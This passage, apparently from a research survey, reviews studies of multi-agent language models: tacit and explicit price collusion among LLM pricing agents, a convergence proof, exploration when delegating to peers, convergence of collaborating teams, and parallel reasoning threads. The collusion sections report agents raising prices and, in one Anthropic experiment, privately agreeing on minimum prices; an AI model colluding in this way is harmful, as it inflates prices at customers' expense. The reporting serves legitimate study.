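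Deshpande and Jacobson call this sustained tacit collusion because the firms kept prices high without an explicit agreement. They argue that the collusion was deliberate because the agents invested well, and because two best-response programs would reach the Nash equilibrium in about three periods from any observed state. But this calculation shows only that a program could find the equilibrium. The researchers also never forced a firm to deviate, so they have no direct evidence that the firms would punish deviation.

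The design also meant that a firm lost unusually little profit by producing less than the equilibrium quantity. The price was 300 divided by total output, so the firms' combined revenue was always 300 and every joint cut in output raised their combined profit. If both firms halved their output from the Nash level of 150, each one's profit would rise from 60 to 97.5. If only one firm cut its output, from 150 to 120, its profit would fall by less than 2. An agent could therefore produce too little for a long time without seeing much loss. Still, random errors should push output up as well as down, so they would not easily explain high prices in all nine runs. The prompt also gave the firm's last output as 150 units, which may have helped GPT-4 find the equilibrium against the two programs.

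### Agents that choose prices

In a Bertrand game, firms choose prices instead of quantities. If their products are identical and customers buy only from the cheapest firm, each firm gains by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so the Nash equilibrium price is at or just above cost. If the products differ, a more expensive firm keeps some customers, so the equilibrium price is higher.

The earlier study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), had two GPT-4 agents sell slightly different products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and wrote plans that were included in its next prompt. Both were told to maximise long-run profit, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

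The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that firms usually sell more at a lower price. Both led to prices above the Nash level, but the first led to much higher prices and brought the firms close to monopoly profits. According to a 2026 revision of the paper, the findings also hold for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Neither prompt told the agents to keep prices high, so the high prices were emergent by the bare-goal standard.

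Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in two ways. First, they measured how agents reacted to each other during normal play. When one firm cut its price, the other tended to charge less for several periods, with the reduction shrinking over time. This fits a strategy of punishment followed by forgiveness, but a similar pattern could appear if each firm moved its price partway towards the other's last price and partway back to its own usual price.

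Second, they changed the agents' reasoning by rewinding the runs to early periods and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which shows that such concerns can affect their pricing. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so this experiment does not show how much of the original pattern the concern explains.

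Bichler and colleagues found that the information agents received could matter more than the form of their answers. They used a market of identical products, where high prices are hardest to maintain. Agents that saw the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost. Prices fell towards the Nash level when agents received only a summary of their own results and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods.

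To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market of differentiated products and ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary had the largest effects, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. The agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their written reasoning notes when they had full records and could see its prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and could not see its prices.

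Seeing more of the other players led copies to collide in the bar games, but in these markets it helped them keep prices high, because each firm could take the other's actions into account. The high prices benefited the firms at their customers' expense.

Other results from the same study show why the punishment test is needed when prices are high. When two copies of UCB, a standard formula for balancing exploration and exploitation, competed with each other, prices ended 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. UCB uses only its own profits and has no model of its rival. In another run, a language-model agent faced a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after a period without one. The agent matched the program's price from the third period. Because a tie counted as a sale, this imitation was enough to raise both prices one step at a time until they reached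 the maximum in period 21.

A third run tested the agent against a learning algorithm that kept its price just below the agent's and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it. This was a single run, but it suggests that such agents can maintain high prices but can't respond quickly when a competitor undercuts them.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game where all had the same wholesale cost and each sought to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

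Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence is much clearer for the private channel, where the agents wrote down an agreement. Identical prices are weaker evidence because competing firms with equal costs would also charge the same price, just above cost, and Anthropic does not report the price level. Similarity between agents also doesn't always help them collude. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

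### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by selling different products or serving different customers, which would be role specialisation in a competitive setting. Suppose the two firms in the worked example can both sell in two identical, separate markets. If they compete in both, each earns 1,800 per round. If each makes 45 units in one market and stays out of the other, each earns 2,025, the same as if they colluded in both.

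A division of this kind is easy to monitor, since any sale in the rival's market breaks it, but firms are more tempted to break it. A firm that enters the other market for one round earns an extra 506. Under the same threat of returning to competition, the probability of another round must be at least 69% to deter entry. The firms also have to settle who takes which market, which is the same problem as in the two-action game.

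One of Anthropic's agents proposed something similar in the first round with a private channel, telling the others that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Anthropic reports that the agents later agreed on minimum prices, but not that they divided the market. Fish and colleagues cite a clearer case from Banchio and Mantegazza, in which Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, bid for several items and could end up dividing the market between them, with higher payoffs than under competition. Because those programs learn from rewards, the result may not carry over to language models whose weights stay fixed.

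Some language-model firms took on different roles within a single market, but the designers had given them different costs. In Deshpande and Jacobson's five-firm market, these costs led to Nash market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than their Nash output and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level, and the smallest firm earned more than twice its Nash profit.

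The small firm did not need a sophisticated strategy to do this, because its best response rises from 50 to about 118 units if the other four firms cut their combined output from 950 to 800. The larger firms' restraint is harder to explain, since similar cuts by their rivals would give them a reason to produce slightly more. The smallest firm's role depended on that restraint. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms with best-response programs, prices fell almost to the Nash level and the smallest firm's extra output largely disappeared.

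Bichler and colleagues report another pair of roles. One agent saw all prices and kept its own high. The other could not see its rival's price but learned to sell just below it. The first agent sometimes lowered its price briefly to win back sales. The researchers had given the two agents different information and different ways to answer, and these differences probably determined which agent led and which undercut.

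### A proof that play approaches equilibrium

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) examines whether agents can reach an equilibrium without special training. It considers games that repeat indefinitely, with every action visible to everyone. The proof requires the agents to have two abilities.

The first is forecasting, in which each agent starts with beliefs about how the others play and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. These beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they don't rule out anything that can actually happen.

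The second requirement is that, from some point on, the agent's plan for the rest of the game is almost the best reply to its own forecast. The agent can play badly for any finite time before that, and it does not need good plans for situations that never arise.

The proof combines these abilities. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that forecasts with a grain of truth become accurate along the path that play actually takes. Each agent then gives a nearly best reply to a nearly correct forecast. Building on work by the economist Thomas Norman, Kang shows that play must then resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. More precisely, for any margin *ε* above zero, play almost surely reaches a point after which it stays within *ε* of an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than *ε* by changing its strategy.

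Language models do not calculate exact best replies, so Kang models them as agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random from their beliefs and give the best reply to it. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss from sampling is at most the chance that two independent draws differ. If an agent gives one hypothesis a 90% probability and another 10%, its expected loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.02. The loss disappears if the agent becomes certain, so Kang also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of hypotheses, that the opponent's true strategy is on the list, and that play eventually identifies that strategy or an equivalent one.

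The theorem does not limit how long the agents take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. In the quantity game with sufficiently patient firms, both endless competition at a quantity of 30 and collusion at 22.5 would satisfy it, so the theorem does not rule out high prices for customers.

Kang tested two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B in five games. They were the prisoner's dilemma, battle of the sexes, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, one between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods, and one between two firms that choose when to run promotions. Each setting had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200:

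| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperative pattern named in the prompt | Named pattern, with payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, with reasoning off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in every game | 0% to 10% |
| Predict the opponent's next move, then act | 100% in every game | 0% in every game | 0% to 15% |
| Sample a strategy for the opponent, then plan | 100% in every game | 99.5% to 100% | 72.7% to 79.1% |

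The first measure is lenient because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so two players tossing coins would score 50%. Scores of 100% are still well above chance and show that this model readily settles into some stable pattern.

The second measure is harder, but the experiment gave the agents more of the answer. The prompt described a cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. In the planning method, the model chose the opponent's likely strategy from a prepared list, and the procedure then simulated possible replies and selected the best. The result shows that a model can carry out a cooperative strategy with this procedure, but not that it would plan this way unaided. Without the procedure, the model never followed the pattern when it knew the payoffs.

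In the promotion game, the firms divide the market over time. One firm runs a promotion in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and a firm that breaks this pattern faces a two-round price war. With known payoffs, the planning agents took turns in 100% of the scored rounds, but they did not work out these roles for themselves because the prompt assigned them.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the limits of the theorem

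Kang excludes from the theorem games in which every player would do worse by committing to one action than by randomising, such as rock-paper-scissors. A player who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices, but one who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited. This mixed strategy is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the players have no fixed pair of moves to settle on.

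Prompted language models seem to struggle to reach stable outcomes in games whose equilibrium requires randomising. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, cite studies of rock-paper-scissors by Silva and by Vidler and Walsh as evidence of this. The lopsided choices that several models made in the silent two-action games are consistent with it.

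Scores from games between copies can hide this kind of bias. If both copies play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, each copy wins as often as it loses on average, just as at equilibrium. But an opponent that always played paper would win half the rounds and lose only a quarter. Researchers therefore need to count how often each move is played or bring in an opponent that exploits the bias.

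The theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, so biased play in that game cannot refute it, but it does cast doubt on the theorem's assumptions. If an agent keeps favouring rock and its opponent does not switch to paper, the opponent has failed either to predict the bias or to respond to it. Agents also predicted poorly in the target-clearing test, where they were usually wrong about which light ball their copy would choose.

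Play can also be unstable in games that do not require individual players to randomise. Sun and Li simulated commuters choosing routes through three road networks, where at equilibrium no commuter could save time by switching. When language models made all the route-switching decisions, traffic remained unstable and did not reliably approach equilibrium. It did so when the models only judged which routes had worked well, because a fixed, hand-designed rule then adjusted the share of commuters on each route in steps that became smaller over time.

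## Exploration and exploitation among agents that consult one another

In most of the games so far, the agents knew the payoff of each outcome from the rules. An agent that asks others for help, however, can only learn whose answers are good by asking. It has to balance returning to the peer that has answered best so far (exploitation) against trying peers that might answer better (exploration), as a gambler does with slot machines.

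### Choosing between two peers

In the simplest test in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, an agent delegates each of 50 arithmetic questions to peer A or peer B. In the main version, A answers correctly 60% of the time and B 50%. Before each choice, the agent sees how often it has asked each peer and how many answers were right. The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

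The agents usually committed early to one peer, in many runs to B, even though their prompt included a warning that a peer with very few attempts "may be underexplored". As a result, the number of questions that went to A clustered near 0 and near 50.

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. If each peer answered 25 questions, the better one would have the better record only about three times in four, and sending all 50 questions to B yields only five fewer correct answers on average than sending them all to A. A version with a wider gap, in which A was right 10% of the time and B 50%, gives stronger evidence. Qwen still frequently sent nearly every question to A there. A lucky start can rarely explain this, because A gets its first question right only one time in ten. The printed prompt lists peer A first, so a preference for the first option may have contributed. GPT-5 explored somewhat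 more than the other two models but also tended to settle on one peer.

This test has only one deciding agent. Each peer is right with a fixed probability and never learns or reacts, so the result describes how an individual explores. A group could do better or worse.

### The upper confidence bound

The researchers compared the agents with UCB, the formula that also set prices in one of the simulated markets. Its full name is the upper confidence bound rule. It scores each peer by its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score:

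average + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the agent has asked that peer. Suppose that after ten rounds A has been right once in three questions and B four times in seven:

| | Peer A | Peer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Bonus | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Score | 1.57 | 1.38 |

A greedy agent, which always picks the best average, would choose B. UCB chooses A because three questions are too few to judge how good A is. If A fails again, its score drops to 1.34 while B's rises to 1.40, and the rule switches to B. Because the logarithm keeps growing, the rule never permanently stops choosing a peer, but it returns to a poor one less and less often. The experiment left out the factor of 2, which makes the bonus smaller but leads to the same choice in this example.

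The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-7B increasing amounts of help when one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| What made the choice | Runs locked onto the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the records and general advice | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
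| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without a language model | 0.0% | 9.8 |

An agent that chose a peer by coin toss and ignored every result would also stick with the worse one half the time. The formula helped, but Qwen could not apply it reliably. With the calculator, Qwen only had to pick the larger of two numbers, so the exploration came from the formula rather than from the model.

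The regret figures are hard to interpret, because always choosing the worse peer for 50 rounds would lose only ten correct answers on average. They may come from longer runs or count something else, such as the number of poor choices.

### How MACE chooses whom to ask

The same study also tested groups in which every agent chooses which peer to consult. Each agent first answers a question alone. In each later round, it picks one peer, reads that peer's latest answer and revises its own.

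In the first kind of group, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two passages. Each copy receives one of ten passages, only two of which are useful, and the assignment changes at random with every question. In the second kind, GPT-5 works with three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on hard mathematics problems from Math500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

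The researchers' remedy for poor exploration is Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration, or MACE, a program that chooses peers for the agents. It describes each possible choice with nine numbers, **x**. Three measure how much the peer's wording differs from the agent's own answer, and three measure how much it differs from everyone's. The others are the peer's past performance, the round and a constant. MACE then picks the peer with the highest value of

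**θ**ᵀ**x** + *α*√(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**)

The first term predicts the reward, using weights **θ** that the program learns from earlier choices. The second is the bonus for uncertainty. **A** summarises the situations in which the agent has already asked that peer, and *α* sets the strength of the bonus. If the constant were the only feature, the bonus after *n* questions to that peer would be *α*/√(1 + *n*), or *α*/2 after three questions and *α*/3 after eight. With all nine features, the bonus can still be large for a peer the agent has often consulted if the situation is unfamiliar.

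The reward is half the sum of the agent's new score and its improvement. When answers are either right or wrong, going from wrong to right earns 1, staying right earns ½, staying wrong earns 0, and going from right to wrong earns −½. Calculating the reward requires the correct answers, which developers often lack for real tasks.

MACE is a hand-designed heuristic. Its weights are learned from experience, but people chose the features, the reward and the formula that makes agents try less familiar peers. Someone who had read the code could predict that the agents would explore, but not which peers they would come to prefer.

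### Prompted exploration against random choice

The researchers compared MACE with agents that saw the same information and a prompt to balance exploration and exploitation. They also tested random choice and a fixed arrangement in which each agent always reads the same neighbour. MACE learned on the first half of the questions, and the researchers froze its weights for the second half. The table gives the average accuracy across agents after the final round, for the first and second halves:

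| How agents chose a peer | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31.3%, 26.9% | 64.5%, 68.3% | 54.0%, 57.6% |
| Prompt to explore | 22.6%, 24.3% | 61.8%, 60.3% | 43.4%, 46.0% |
| Random | 27.3%, 23.8% | 56.1%, 57.6% | 47.5%, 43.9% |
| Fixed neighbour | 27.0%, 24.7% | 59.9%, 54.2% | 46.0%, 45.2% |

MACE performed best in every comparison. In the first half, prompted agents did worse than random choice on HotpotQA and GPQA but better on Math500. In the second half, they did slightly better than random choice on all three. On another test of the same kind as HotpotQA, prompted agents got 12.3% right, compared with 16.2% for random choice and 18.2% for MACE using the weights it had learned on HotpotQA.

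On HotpotQA, an agent does worse if it always consults the same peer. The passages move with every question, so that peer starts with a useful one only a fifth of the time. If several agents all consult the same peer, only that peer's information spreads, while choosing at random reaches more of the group. The prompted agents often kept consulting a single peer, and describing their options in words instead of numbers made no real difference.

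Two variants of the method support this explanation. MACE scored only 21.0% and 19.3% on HotpotQA without its exploration bonus. UCB reached 29.3% in the first half, when it kept moving between peers. The researchers froze its records in the second half, so each agent kept the same ranking of peers, and the score fell to 22.7%, slightly below random choice.

The evidence from the mixed groups is less clear. On GPQA, prompted GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions, which the researchers present as commitment to an arbitrary early favourite. But Qwen was the strongest of the three small models before any discussion, getting 35% of its answers right, against 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. So GPT-5's choice was reasonable, even though it had barely tested the alternatives.

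Much of MACE's advantage in these groups came from spreading GPT-5's answers to weaker agents. In the second half of Math500, Mistral rose from 6% to 63%, while GPT-5 rose from 84.0% to 87.8%. With random peers, GPT-5 ended at 88.5%. A developer who needed only one answer would have done better asking GPT-5 alone than picking a random member of the MACE group.

When the agents were more alike, it mattered less whom they asked. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, MACE finished at 74.7% and 76.5% on GPQA, and prompted agents finished at 72.7% and 72.2%. Regret was similar for both. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, MACE scored 47.8% and 50.5%, and prompted agents scored 46.9% and 46.4%.

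One extension of MACE also rewards choices that help in later rounds. With this extension, agents tended to consult different subsets of their peers, so the group as a whole consulted more of its members than it did with the prompt. No rule assigned these subsets, and the pattern resembles role specialisation, but it did not consistently improve the answers.

### What the regret bound guarantees

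The study also proves a limit on MACE's expected regret after *T* interactions:

2*α*ₜ√(2*TNd* ln(1 + *T*/(*dλ*))) + 3/2

Here *N* is the number of peers, *d* is the number of features, and *λ* is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. The bonus strength *α*ₜ grows no faster than the square root of ln *T*. Total regret therefore grows no faster than √*T* ln *T*, so the average regret per interaction shrinks towards zero.

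A greedy agent has no such guarantee. Suppose it asks each of the two peers from the main test once. A fails and B succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A's average is then 0, and B's stays above 0 however often B fails later, so the agent never asks A again. From then on, it gets an average of 0.1 fewer correct answers per round than it would by asking A. The study's second theorem gives a case with more peers in which a greedy agent's expected regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

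The guarantee for MACE assumes that rewards depend on the features in a fixed, linear way, but real peers revise their answers as they learn. The bound is also loose. For the 1,500 interactions in the first half of HotpotQA, it exceeds 2,300 even if *α*ₜ is 1, which is more reward than an agent could lose. The theorem describes the long run, so the evidence that MACE helps in runs of this length comes from the experiments.

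### Single agents before and since

Work on single agents had already found weak exploration. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* cites *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), in which models explored too little in slot-machine tasks. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) reported that models with better language understanding and reasoning explored better, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), Harris and Slivkins found that models were worse than simple linear regression at using past results but good at suggesting candidates to try. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models often committed early to the best option nearby and did worse than simple exploration rules.

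Newer models still have trouble, though not always by exploring too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave models 60 noisy measurements with which to find a good candidate among 160,000. A high reading could be a good candidate or luck, so each measurement could either test something new or check an earlier result. On their artificial task, the search started from a candidate worth 6.87, and the best was worth 8.76:

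| | Measurements spent on repeats | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule that tries neighbours of its best candidate | 23.8% | 7.87 |
| Rule that estimates the value of each part of a candidate | 37.6% | 7.93 |

Opus repeated measurements too often, while Gemini repeated them too little and often chose a winner after a single reading. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because Karim and Keon report each rule at its best setting. On one of two real protein datasets, Sol chose better than every rule, though its lead was uncertain.

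Opus and two older models repeated fewer measurements when given a list of untried candidates, while a tidy summary of their own readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeat measurements because they run out of new candidates worth trying. That explanation cannot account for the delegation results, because an agent with two peers always knows what the alternative is.

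Option names can also discourage exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compared helpful and misleading names for three options over nine turns. In the plain slot-machine version, misleading names raised Qwen3-32B's normalised regret from 0.00 to 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 0.13 to 0.27. Gemini tried nearly all the options under both kinds of name, while Qwen tried fewer than two on average. In a group, an impressive job title could mislead agents about a peer in the same way.

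### Provers that settle on one line of reasoning

A team searching for a proof has to try different ideas as well as different peers. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe how collaborating agents tend to converge too soon on the same line of reasoning. They call this line of reasoning an "idea basin" because agents that settle into one tend to stay there. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

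Lattimer and colleagues tested three arrangements of GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| A phased organisation that explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer | 78% |

The team of four did better than the independent agents, so working together helped despite the tendency to converge. The phased organisation, which also sought out alternatives, solved more than twice as many problems as the independent agents. It solved only about five more than the team of four, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

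The agents found the mathematics themselves, but people designed the phases, drawing on research into human organisations. The result shows that a designer can induce wider exploration, but not whether a team would organise itself this way. The best structure also depends on the task. On another set of tasks, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams, and the better structure gained up to 13 points.

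A single agent can also get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) reports that separate runs of the same research agent often levelled off at very different scores, and that considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. He periodically split the agent into parallel copies that kept its files but started with an empty conversation, then continued from the most successful copy. Across 13 long tasks, this raised the average normalised score by 66.0% over a single run and 44.4% over the best of several independent runs, using the same amount of computing. Some of the early settling in groups may therefore come from each agent's own history. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites similar evidence from Tan and colleagues, whose agents solved far fewer tasks when they inherited a record of failed attempts than when they started afresh.

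Prompts can also shape when agents explore. *AIM* (2026) requires a research agent to state whether each new branch will explore or exploit, based on a map of the ideas so far. The agent explored more in early iterations and exploited more later. The method requires the agent to use the map and make a choice for each branch, but the agent decides when to explore and when to exploit.

### When shared solutions reduce variety

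Agents that see one another's finished work may copy it before exploring alternatives. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested this on optimisation tasks with teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older models. The average distance between the agents' solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after they read one another's complete answers, and most of the convergence happened in a single round.

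The table shows how much interaction changed the quality of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with letting the same agents work independently:

| Method | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Planning followed by execution | −0.163 | −0.145 |
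| Independent proposals, then one synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Teams of copies of one model had less variety to lose, and most kinds of interaction helped them a little. Teams of different models did better when they kept their proposals separate until the end. Even then, the final step usually copied the best proposal instead of combining several. No method beat the best single-agent approach on average.

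Convergence is harmless if the agents converge on the best answer. On one task, GPT-4o produced the same trivial solution every time and scored 0.71, while the other two models scored at most 0.14. Without that task, the estimated benefit of mixing models falls from 0.188 to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the case that the variety was valuable.

Whether mixing models helped also depended on the type of error. In a packing problem with a weight limit, where a critic can easily spot an overweight selection, debate between different models gave a valid answer in all ten runs, while debate between copies of one model did so in two. In a problem that forbids any three evenly spaced numbers, where violations are hard to find, different models succeeded in none of ten runs and copies succeeded in six.

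More rounds may not restore lost variety. Evans (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, reports that interacting models' outputs kept converging in meaning over 200 to 1,000 rounds, even when the wording varied. Thirteen interventions, including changes to prompts, sampling and the mix of agents, did not reliably prevent the convergence. The systems were closed, so the models had little besides one another's text to work from.

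### Sharing results that a scorer can check

Agents can gain a lot from sharing findings when they have an outside measure of progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents exchanged findings through a common directory, without assigned roles or a leader. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents and about 4.9 times as many tokens.

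The average comes from very uneven results across games. The team solved only four of the 25 games in any run, and one of those, which it solved in every run, accounts for half of its total. It solved another 65% of the time, although 64 independent attempts at that game had all failed.

The agents also moved from exploring to exploiting when asked to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents began with different methods. When one found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, and each then worked on a different part. One agent later fell behind, then took the lead by combining its own version with another's improvement. The team's final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

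The initial variety was built into the setup rather than emergent. The prompt told each agent to claim a distinct approach after considering those already taken, and the shared file system let only one agent claim each numbered slot. The prompt also told agents to adopt a colleague's method only when it had clearly better results, and to keep one meaningful variation of their own. The agents decided who tried what and how to combine the results. The main comparison is between this whole procedure and no communication, so it does not separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of telling agents to differ. Other designs protect dissent more directly. For example, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes a learned team strategy that assigns one agent to assess every claim outside the emerging consensus.

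Sharing also adds overhead, which may be too much for agents with few moves. When Park and colleagues gave each of five agents a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse in both games tested than one agent with the full number. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks where the available feedback may not reliably rank partial solutions, a team of two did better than a single attempt but no better than two independent attempts.

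## Parallel reasoning threads that read one another as they write

The agents with a shared directory could read another agent's finding only after that agent had posted it. *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) and *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) remove that wait. Both methods run several threads (separate streams of text) of one model at once and let every thread read the others' sentences before they are finished. Both papers used existing models without further training. Each thread is a very simple agent whose only action is to write the next piece of text.

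### How a thread reads another thread's text

Language models are usually transformers, which process text as tokens (word fragments). Each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The value carries information about the token, and the key determines when other tokens use that information. To choose the next token, the model computes a query from the latest token and then performs a step called attention, in which it compares the query with all the stored keys and mixes the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the model stores them in a key-value cache.

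Normally each thread searches only the prompt and its own text. Both methods extend the search to the other threads' keys and values, so a thread reads their text as if it were part of its own context. In Group Think, the next token of each thread depends on

*I*, *X*⁽¹⁾, *X*⁽²⁾, …, *X*⁽ᴺ⁾

Here *I* is the prompt and *X*⁽ⁿ⁾ is everything thread *n* has written up to the previous step. When all the threads write in a single pass, none can read what another is writing at that step.

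Running more threads adds little time to each step. A model serving one user spends most of each step moving its weights from memory to the processor, and several threads can share one transfer. In a test by Rodionov and colleagues, a step took 49.7 milliseconds with one thread and 58.1 with four.

The software must also give every token a position, because word order affects meaning. The models in these studies rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so how well a query matches a key depends on the distance between their tokens. One version of Group Think reserves a block of positions for each thread. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, the prompt ends at position 100, thread 1 writes in positions 111 to 160, and thread 2 writes in 171 to 220. Both blocks fill up at the same time, so thread 1 reads thread 2's text at positions later than its own. Cesa, Hehn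 and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaneRoPE* that this never happens in a model's original training.

Hogwild! avoids this by giving each thread its own arrangement, in which its own text always comes last. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, Alice has written 20 and Bob has written 30:

| Text | Positions when Alice reads | Positions when Bob reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 |
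| Alice's unfinished paragraph | 130 to 149 | 100 to 119 |
| Bob's unfinished paragraph | 100 to 129 | 120 to 149 |

The software stores each block once and rotates the reader's query to keep the relative distances correct, because recomputing every key for each reader would be slow. When a thread finishes a paragraph, the software moves that paragraph to the end of a common history, as in a group chat.

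### A small example

Suppose two threads must list seven fruits between them, and each writes one word per step. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | Thread 1 writes | Thread 2 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | apple |
| 2 | pear | Duplicate. |
| 3 | plum | Tropical: |
| 4 | cherry | mango |
| 5 | peach | papaya |

At step 1, neither thread can see the other's word, and both choose the same obvious fruit. From step 2, both can see the repeat. Thread 2 abandons its item and announces a category, which thread 1 can read from step 4. They finish in five steps. One thread working alone would need seven, and a pair that never chose the same item or discussed the task would need four.

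The run succeeds because only one thread changes course. If both had reacted in the same way, both would have announced tropical fruit and then written "mango", like the copies that kept reaching for the same ball in the target-clearing test. Different names, such as Thinker 1 and Thinker 2, and random sampling can make real threads behave differently. A collision also wastes little work, since the threads can detect it after a single token.

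### Lists, shortest paths and programs

Hsu and colleagues tested two Llama models on three kinds of task. They measured how much of a task the threads had jointly completed after a given number of tokens per thread:

| Task | Model | Result compared with one thread |
|---|---|---|
| List 100 different items, such as boys' names | Llama 3.1 8B | *N* threads start out nearly *N* times as fast, but the advantage shrinks as the list fills up |
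| Update a table of shortest paths between five points | Llama 3.3 70B | Four threads take about half as long |
| Write a Python program with several parts | Llama 3.1 8B | One thread stalls far from a solution, while four or more can come close to one |

A fairer comparison is with the same number of threads working independently. When each thread could write only a little, Group Think did about as well as independent threads, because it spent some tokens on coordination. Its advantage grew with more threads or longer texts, as the independent threads increasingly repeated one another.

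The transcripts show how the threads divided the lists. At the start of one run, five threads wrote 42 boys' names without an exact repeat. One thread began with Greek and Roman names, another used Arabic, Hebrew and African names, and a third used Chinese, Japanese and Korean names. The other two both used English names, so the division was imperfect. In other runs, threads divided countries by continent and athletes by sport.

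Hsu and colleagues also report that threads writing programs quickly noticed duplicated work and switched to something else. The example they print is less clear-cut, because one thread claimed the task of calculating students' average scores, remarked that Thinker 4 had already started on it, and still wrote essentially the same function.

### Two threads on mathematics and physics problems

Rodionov and colleagues used models trained to reason at length, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They began with bundles of five school mathematics questions, which are easy to divide, and moved on to 817 harder problems with no obvious way to divide them. On the harder set, two QwQ threads reached correct answers in fewer steps than a single thread. The pair also beat two independent threads whose solutions the model combined at the end, and a method that writes an outline and then fills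 in its points in parallel.

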